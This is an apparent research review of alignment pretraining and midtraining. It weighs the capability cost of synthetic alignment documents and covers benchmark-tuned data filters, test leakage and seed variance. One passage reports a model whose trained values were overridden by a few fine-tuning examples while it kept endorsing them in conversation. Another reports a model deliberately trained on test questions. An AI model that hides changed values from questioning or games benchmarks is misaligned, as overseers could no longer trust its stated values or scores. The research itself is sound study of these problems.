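*Alignment Pretraining* reports a reduction of 2 to 4 points and calls it a minimal safety tax. Averaging the seven scores in each row gives a loss of about 4.6 points for the model with documents throughout. ARC-Easy and PIQA, which each fell by 11 points, account for more than two thirds of that loss.

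The two late models lost about 2 points on average, and much of that came from MMLU, where both fell from 53 to 47 percent. That drop is far too large to be sampling error. The paper describes MMLU as largely unchanged, which roughly fits the model with documents throughout, which lost 2 points, but not the late models.

A shortage of ordinary text cannot explain the losses either. The team added the documents to the full corpus, so the models still trained on all 550 billion tokens of other text.

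### Testing the explanations

The Geodesic team suggests that DCLM's developers had tuned their corpus on MMLU, ARC-Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so adding any text not chosen for those benchmarks would lower the scores. It also notes that adding the documents throughout the training data changed its order. The team could afford only one run per recipe, at about 20,000 GPU-hours or $35,000 each, so it could not measure how much results varied between random seeds.

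The full results include models that help test these explanations. Misaligned documents are a good control for aligned ones because they describe the same kinds of situation in the same forms and amounts. Adding aligned documents to the filtered corpus repeats the experiment on slightly different text. The table shows the change in average score relative to a model trained on the same corpus without added documents. Individual scores are rounded to whole percentages, so the changes could be off by a few tenths of a point.

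| When the documents were added | Aligned, unfiltered corpus | Misaligned, unfiltered corpus | Aligned, filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | −4.6 | −3.3 | −1.1 |
| In midtraining | −2.1 | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| At the very end | −1.9 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

The tuning explanation correctly predicts which scores fell most. With aligned documents throughout, the four tuned benchmarks lost an average of 7.3 points and the other three lost 1.0. Among those three, however, PopQA scores were already too low to fall far, and IFEval scores depend mainly on post-training. Filtering also replaced almost a tenth of the pretraining text, yet the four tuned scores fell by less than a point on average. The replacements were other DCLM pages, which may have reduced the effect, but if the corpus was so finely tuned that 1 percent new text lowered those scores by 7 points, filtering should have lowered them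 more than it did.

Data order could have affected only the models that received documents throughout pretraining. The late models started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the unfiltered baseline, so the order of pretraining data cannot have caused their 6-point drop on MMLU.

Chance is harder to rule out, and the pattern of losses suggests that it played a large part. If aligned documents damaged a particular ability, scores on the same benchmark should have dropped on both corpora. On the filtered corpus, models trained with aligned documents throughout scored about a point higher on ARC-Easy and PIQA, but their GSM8K score fell from 35 to 24 percent. The late models on that corpus scored 52 percent on MMLU, only a point below their baseline.

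PIQA scores may also reflect how well the assistants handled the question format. The unfiltered baseline shares its pretraining with O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, which scored 76 percent on PIQA as a base model after a different midtraining. After post-training, the baseline scored 66 percent, and the model with aligned documents throughout scored 55 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A model that scores this low may still have the knowledge but express its answers badly.

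Comparing the aligned models with the misaligned ones gives an estimate of how much the aligned conduct itself lowers scores. The aligned models scored 1.3, 0.7 and 1.4 points lower at the three stages. With full test sets, the difference between two seven-benchmark averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points, not counting seed variation. The late aligned models' lower MMLU scores explain at least half of the last two gaps, and that drop did not recur on the filtered corpus. The good conduct in the documents therefore probably lowered the average by a point or less, and perhaps not at all.

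The rest of the loss, if it is real, came from adding a large amount of synthetic text. Nobody had selected the documents for educational value, and they covered a narrow range of situations thousands of times. Rewriting projects such as BeyondWeb raised scores with synthetic text designed to teach general knowledge, but the Geodesic documents had a different purpose and produced a small positive alignment tax.

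### Moral reflections inside ordinary documents

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder and colleagues took ordinary web documents and inserted short comments in the voice of the assistant they wanted to create. A comment might, for example, make a moral judgment about the passage just before it. The language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the comments using a constitution of 35 principles on subjects such as honesty, dignity and the use of power.

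They started from a 500-billion-token sample of Dolma 3 and added a comment to every document that the SafeLM classifier scored 3 or above, along with an equal amount of text that it scored lower. Many of the documents flagged as harmful were ordinary pages, because the classifier produces so many false positives. In total, they commented on 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55 percent of the training text.

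A special token marks where each comment begins. The model cannot use the comment when it predicts the rest of the document, and the later words keep their original position numbers. The model therefore learns the original text almost as it would have without the comments, which should limit any harm to capability.

Minder and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion. At each size, they compared five versions:

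- a standard model with no comments
- a filtered model, which read the flagged documents but was not trained to predict them
- a model that saw comments throughout pretraining
- a model that saw them only in midtraining
- a model that saw them at both stages

All five then had the same post-training, on 300,000 conversations whose answers a language model had rewritten to match the new persona.

### Capability and safety with the reflections

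Minder and colleagues tested the base models on the same nine benchmarks that SafeLM's developers used, and the assistants on a somewhat different set. They plotted the scores and found them broadly similar across all five versions at both sizes. Adding comments throughout pretraining did not clearly lower the scores, but it did not raise them either. The error bars account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so a loss or gain of about a point could have gone undetected.

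The filtered model also performed much like the standard one, with no clear gain or loss in its scores, even though it learned nothing directly from 27.6 billion tokens of flagged text (5.5 percent of the corpus). This result usefully adds to the SafeLM experiment, whose web pages had already passed a strict educational filter.

The larger models that saw comments in midtraining scored slightly lower. Minder and colleagues suggest that this was chance, or that the models used some of their limited capacity to represent the persona instead of facts. Another possible cause is the longer final stage of training, which had about 73,000 steps instead of the usual 25,000 because each annotated document took up a whole training sequence. But the smaller models also had a longer final stage and showed no such drop.

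The safety gains were much clearer. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the larger model trained with comments throughout chose risky actions about 18 percentage points less often than the standard model. For the smaller model, the difference was only about 2 points. Adding comments only in midtraining did not improve these choices, but it was enough to make the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. None of the versions refused noticeably more harmless requests.

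To check whether the content of the comments mattered, Minder and colleagues trained a smaller model with short document summaries in place of the comments. This model followed the constitution hardly better than the standard model and was only slightly harder to jailbreak. Adding synthetic text to documents therefore did not by itself produce the safety gain.

Much of the improvement also depended on post-training that matched the persona. Jailbreak attacks on the model with comments at both stages succeeded 12 percent of the time after training on answers in the persona's voice, but 39 percent of the time after training on the original answers to the same prompts. Capability scores differed by at most 1.6 points between the two kinds of post-training.

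Another comparison supports the earlier conclusion that SafeLM's over-refusal comes largely from its post-training. The released assistant refused 33.2 percent of the harmless requests in this test. When Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, the rate fell to 17.3 percent, about the same as for their own models. However, jailbreaks succeeded more often with this post-training.

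Training on the comments takes little compute, but generating them took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice the 6,300 needed to pretrain the 3-billion-parameter model. A developer could reuse the comments for many models. They require no extra compute when someone uses the finished assistant, so the method has almost no alignment tax by Leike's preferred measure.

### Whether the benefit lasts

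A small loss of capability is easier to accept if the safety gain survives later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents linking helpful AI systems with concern for animals. The model scored 77 percent on their 26-question test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison favoured the documents, which gave the model about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers did. They found no loss of capability, which is unsurprising after only about 5 million tokens of training. The advantage on the compassion test disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

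OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test on a larger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the Geodesic team's aligned documents, another on the same amount of its misaligned documents, and a third on neither. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other problems to teach all three to reason, without any safety training.

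The copies did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, or on Codeforces programming problems. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. A loss as large as the one in *Alignment Pretraining* could easily have gone unnoticed. The long reasoning training may also have evened out earlier differences.

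The effect on behaviour was weaker than in the Geodesic experiments. On the original multiple-choice questions, the copy trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst. In more realistic conversations, these two usually behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When carrying out tasks, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may help simply by making the model more aware of alignment failures, so it learns good behaviour faster during later training.

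In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training can override such documents, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about charter-following AIs, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13 percent.

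The altered model could still describe the charter and still endorsed it in conversation, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change. Real post-training data may well contain a few examples that conflict with a developer's intentions. However, Baines and colleagues cite more successful work at Anthropic, in which training on documents about a constitution improved behaviour on unfamiliar tasks, and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning.

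## Quality filters that favour text resembling the benchmarks

The Geodesic team blamed part of its models' loss of capability on the DCLM web corpus, because DCLM's developers tuned it on several of the benchmarks used to evaluate the models. Many of the other experiments also used web text that developers filtered with benchmark scores in mind. Such a filter can raise scores by selecting text that looks like test questions, without making the model much better at anything else.

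### Benchmark questions hidden among web pages

In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) at the French research institute Inria tested how highly quality classifiers rate benchmark questions. They took 15 questions from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K and 10 from GPQA, wrote up each one with its solution as a separate document, and mixed these 35 documents with 99,965 pages from FineWeb. They then ranked all 100,000 documents with four classifiers.

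The DCLM classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5 percent. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked benchmark questions high, but less consistently. The classifier that the Inria team trained for its Gaperon language models did not noticeably favour benchmark questions.

If a developer keeps only the top 5 percent of pages, a benchmark question that has leaked onto the web becomes about 20 times as common in the remaining text. DCLM's developers kept the top 10 percent, so the factor is at most 10. Real leaked questions may also rank lower than these neat documents did, because they often share a page with menus, adverts or other material.

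The classifier's training explains the ranking. It is a fastText model, a small program that scores a page by its words and short phrases. As *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes, DCLM's developers trained it on about 400,000 documents, half random web pages and half examples of good text. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A classifier trained on these examples learns to favour a question followed by a direct answer and some reasoning, which is also the form of a solved exam question. News articles gain no such advantage because, as *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) points out, they are common on the web but largely absent from the good examples.

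FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from a language model's ratings of how useful each page would be for teaching in schools, so it too may favour exam questions. The Gaperon classifier learned from ratings of accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, none of which refers to teaching or questions.

Such classifiers also detect features other than resemblance to the benchmarks. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* describes one that used page length as a sign of quality because its examples of good text happened to be short. The pages it rated highest were not always the most similar to the benchmark questions.

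### Whether leaked questions raise the scores

Godey and colleagues searched for MMLU questions in the training data of two generations of OLMo. They found exact matches for 1 percent of the questions in the first generation's data and for 24 percent in the second's, which included DCLM. Some matches are false positives, since a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear in unrelated text.

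The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest. If leakage caused the whole gap, it added about 1.5 points to the model's MMLU score (0.24 × 6.2). The true effect is probably smaller, because models trained on other data also did better on the matched questions, which may be easier.

DCLM's developers deleted the MMLU and HellaSwag questions they could find in the training data and trained a new model with 7 billion parameters. It scored 52.7 on MMLU and 78.4 on HellaSwag, compared with 51.8 and 77.9 before the deletion. Exact copies of the questions therefore do not explain DCLM's high scores, although the search may have missed reworded copies. Most of the advantage probably comes from text that resembles the benchmarks in subject and form.

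### Gaperon's benchmark scores and its writing

The Gaperon models did poorly on benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1 on six English tests with five solved examples in the prompt, compared with 77.7 for the slightly smaller OLMo-2. But when both continued recent scientific abstracts, the language model Llama 3.3 70B rated Gaperon's text more favourably.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it appears. An earlier Llama model supplied the quality ratings for Gaperon's filter, using some of the same criteria as the judge, so the judge may have favoured the kind of text the filter selected. A large share of Gaperon's training was also in French, and Godey and colleagues list several technical choices that may have lowered its scores.

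In a fairer test, they trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each. The two best models were trained on FineWeb-Edu and on the pages that their own classifier rated in the top tenth. A filter can therefore raise benchmark scores without strongly favouring benchmark questions, at least for models of this size.

Godey and colleagues also trained a version called Garlic on the benchmarks' test questions to see the effect of deliberate cheating. The MMLU score rose from 52.0 to 64.9, while the judge's ratings for coherence, style and originality each fell by about half a point out of five. Garlic also improved on some tests that were not in its training data, so a gain on an unseen test can come from training on similar questions. One version of Garlic scored 55.2 on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, up from 39.4, but scores on a test of story endings barely changed.

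### How developers chose the filters

DCLM compared several kinds of filter and several sets of good examples by training models and testing them. Its main score, CORE, averages 22 tasks on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Examples of good text | Share of pages kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
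| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and linked pages | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |

They chose the filter in the first row, which scored highest on both measures. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe a similar process in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They considered more than fifty filtering rules, trained over 70 models with 1.7 billion parameters, and judged each step by a fixed group of benchmarks. For FineWeb-Edu, they set the threshold at 3 out of 5 because that gave the best overall score. The practice continues in newer corpora such as *FLUX* (2026), which combines two classifiers and uses the thresholds that gave the highest MMLU and average scores.

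Selecting data by results is reasonable, but it makes the corpus a demanding baseline for a safety intervention. Suppose that an intervention moves the corpus a distance d in some direction. The score then changes by roughly

ΔS ≈ gd − ½kd²

where g is the slope of the score in that direction and k describes how sharply the curve bends. On a raw crawl, g may be large and positive, so even a crude filter helps. If developers have already tuned the corpus to a local best, g is close to zero and only the loss remains.

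In one experiment, *DataComp-LM* replaced a third of each corpus with Wikipedia, books, research papers, code and Stack Exchange posts, then trained models with 1 billion parameters.

| Web corpus | CORE, web text only | CORE, with other sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
| RedPajama's web pages | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 |
| DCLM | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 |

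If the added sources had been a safety intervention, it would have shown a negative alignment tax in a study based on C4 and a positive one in a study based on DCLM. However, replacing a third of DCLM lowered performance by only 1.2 points, which is another reason to doubt that diluting it by 1 percent caused the Geodesic team's larger losses.

SafeLM had a similar baseline. Penedo and colleagues used seven of its nine benchmarks, all except GSM8K and TriviaQA, when they designed FineWeb, the source of SafeLM's web pages. Safety filtering therefore had little chance of raising those seven scores further.

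Rewriting was more likely than filtering to raise quality scores, because it can change a page's style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages as Wikipedia-style articles while keeping the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 or 7 percent of the pages crossed the threshold for inclusion. A safety rewrite in textbook prose could therefore look like an improvement in quality even if it added nothing useful.

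These corpora are only the best of the options their developers tried. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted pages by topic and format, such as tutorial or news article, and chose a mixture that suited MMLU and HellaSwag. Applying that mixture raised the average score on nine benchmarks by 2.0 points for FineWeb-Edu's filter and 1.0 point for DCLM's. A safety filter also changes the mixture of topics, so it could raise benchmark scores by accident.

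The same study tested how much of a quality filter's benefit comes from topics and formats alone. Training on random pages, mixed to match the proportions of topics and formats that FineWeb-Edu's filter would have selected, gave 84 percent of the filter's benchmark gain. For DCLM's filter, the figure was 35 percent. A safety study could use the same control, training a model on random pages with the same mix of topics and formats as the filtered corpus.

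### When a filter is too strict

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Leo Gao, 2021) had already shown the danger of relying too heavily on a quality score. Gao, at EleutherAI, filtered Common Crawl with a fastText classifier that favoured web pages linked from Reddit. He discarded between 41 and 93 percent of the documents and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on text from the rest. Every model had 40 gigabytes of training text, however strict the filter.

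The average over 13 tasks rose, then fell as the filter became stricter. Some tasks showed no clear trend, but on almost every task the strictest filter was not the best. Gao attributed the decline to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A mild filter removes obvious junk, but a very strict one keeps pages that superficially resemble the good examples and discards good writing of other kinds.

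To test this, he measured how much of the remaining text resembled books or medical abstracts. Both shares eventually fell sharply as filtering became stricter. These falls began at somewhat milder settings than the main drops in scores on LAMBADA, which uses passages from novels, and PubMedQA, which uses medical questions. The classifier was therefore removing useful kinds of text as well as poor text.

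An overly strict quality filter can also make a later safety intervention look beneficial. If the baseline data has too little variety, adding almost any competent text may raise scores. A safety study could check this by adding the same amount of ordinary text from pages the filter discarded.

### How much identical recipes differ

Choosing between filters requires knowing how much benchmark scores vary by chance. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the initial random numbers. The table gives the standard deviation between runs, averaged over the course of training, and the score gap that two runs of the same recipe would exceed about one time in twenty (1.96 × √2 times the standard deviation).

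| Benchmark | Standard deviation | Gap between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| MMLU, answer letters | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| MMLU, answer text | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| PIQA | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| TriviaQA | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.11 | 3.1 |

By this standard, SafeLM's gains from rephrasing on ARC-Challenge (1.8 points) and MMLU (1.3) could be due to seed variation, but its 2.2-point loss on TriviaQA probably isn't. SafeLM's models were smaller, so the comparison is approximate. Madaan and colleagues did not test Winogrande. Without that benchmark, SafeLM's average lead shrinks to about 0.3 points.

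The seed variation that Niklaus and colleagues measured implies that two training runs with the same recipe but different seeds would differ in their average score over many benchmarks by more than 0.4 to 1.4 points about one time in twenty. SafeLM's lead of 0.7 points falls within that range.

Data order also adds variation. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained twenty models with 1 billion parameters, changing the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints, or saved copies, of a single run. On ARC-Challenge, scores from the last 30 checkpoints of one run spanned 1.7 points. A team with only one run can therefore use its final checkpoints to roughly estimate the noise, and average their scores to reduce it.

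DCLM acknowledges that it could not sufficiently explore variation between training runs, and Penedo and colleagues trained two models for each version of their data. This variation does not explain their large gains, but some choices that produced smaller gains may have looked better by chance.

### How rankings change with the test

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested the effect of openly tuning pretraining data to benchmarks. The method selects web pages that resemble a benchmark's practice questions. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and tested them on ten standard benchmarks and 39 other tasks.

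| How the pages were selected | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| To match the ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To match the 39 other tasks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model trained on pages chosen for the ten benchmarks scored the best of the three on those tests and the worst on the others. A researcher who compared the models only on the ten benchmarks would have chosen the data that did worst on the other tests. Leaked questions did not cause this pattern, since removing them from the data lowered the average on the ten benchmarks by only 0.2 points in a smaller experiment.

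The format of a question can affect a model's score as much as the training data does. Madaan and colleagues' models scored 25.9 percent on MMLU, about the same as guessing, when they had to choose an answer letter. The same models scored 37.5 percent when the evaluators compared the probabilities of the answers' full text. This effect may be why the small models trained on 4chan posts scored higher on MMLU than SafeLM did. It also suggests that a corpus full of questions and answers could raise MMLU scores just by teaching a model the letter format sooner.

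The number of solved examples in the prompt can also reverse a ranking. In Godey and colleagues' tests on five English benchmarks, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters led the similarly sized OLMo-2 by 4.2 points when given five examples, but trailed it by 3.8 points when given none. These models differ in much more than their data, but a comparison of two corpora could depend on the prompt in the same way.

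Accuracy and loss may disagree as well. In *Organize the Web*, models with 1 billion parameters had the following results.

| Filter | Benchmark average | HellaSwag | Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond basic cleaning | 51.6 | 57.5 | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2 | 56.0 | 14.7 |
| DCLM | 55.1 | 59.0 | 14.0 |

Both filters raised the benchmark average but made the model worse at predicting held-out text. Some of that decline may be harmless, because models rarely need to predict adverts well. Overall perplexity doesn't show whether the decline is on adverts or on news, fiction or medicine.

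Rankings of data preparation methods are more stable across model sizes when the benchmarks stay the same. DCLM compared ten methods and found a correlation of 0.96 between CORE scores at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Small experiments can therefore predict which data will do best on a given set of tests, but not necessarily which data will make the most capable model.

### Tests for a claimed gain

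A study that claims a capability gain from safety data should remove benchmark questions from all its training text, including reworded copies in synthetic documents. It should also test the model on questions written after the corpus was fixed. Garlic's result on CareQA suggests that some of these questions should have an unfamiliar format, such as open answers instead of multiple choice, so that practice with exam questions cannot account for the gain.

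Researchers should report held-out loss separately for news, fiction, medicine, law, code and ordinary conversation. If a safety filter raises the benchmark average but worsens the loss on medical text, it has improved one ability and weakened another. Heineman and colleagues also recommend measuring a model's loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, which is usually less noisy than accuracy. This measure still depends on the choice of questions, so it does not replace the loss on ordinary text.

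Both the baseline and the intervention need several training runs with different initial weights and data orders. With four runs of each and a variation of 0.3 points between runs, a gain of 0.7 points would be fairly clear, but a gain of 0.3 would not.

The gain should also remain after both models receive identical post-training, which may teach the baseline the same question formats. Post-training should itself be repeated, because results differ between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error from a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Scores on small reasoning tests vary even more. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), scores for the same model had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when only the random seed for generating answers changed. One of those tests has 30 questions,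 so a single extra correct answer adds more than 3 points.
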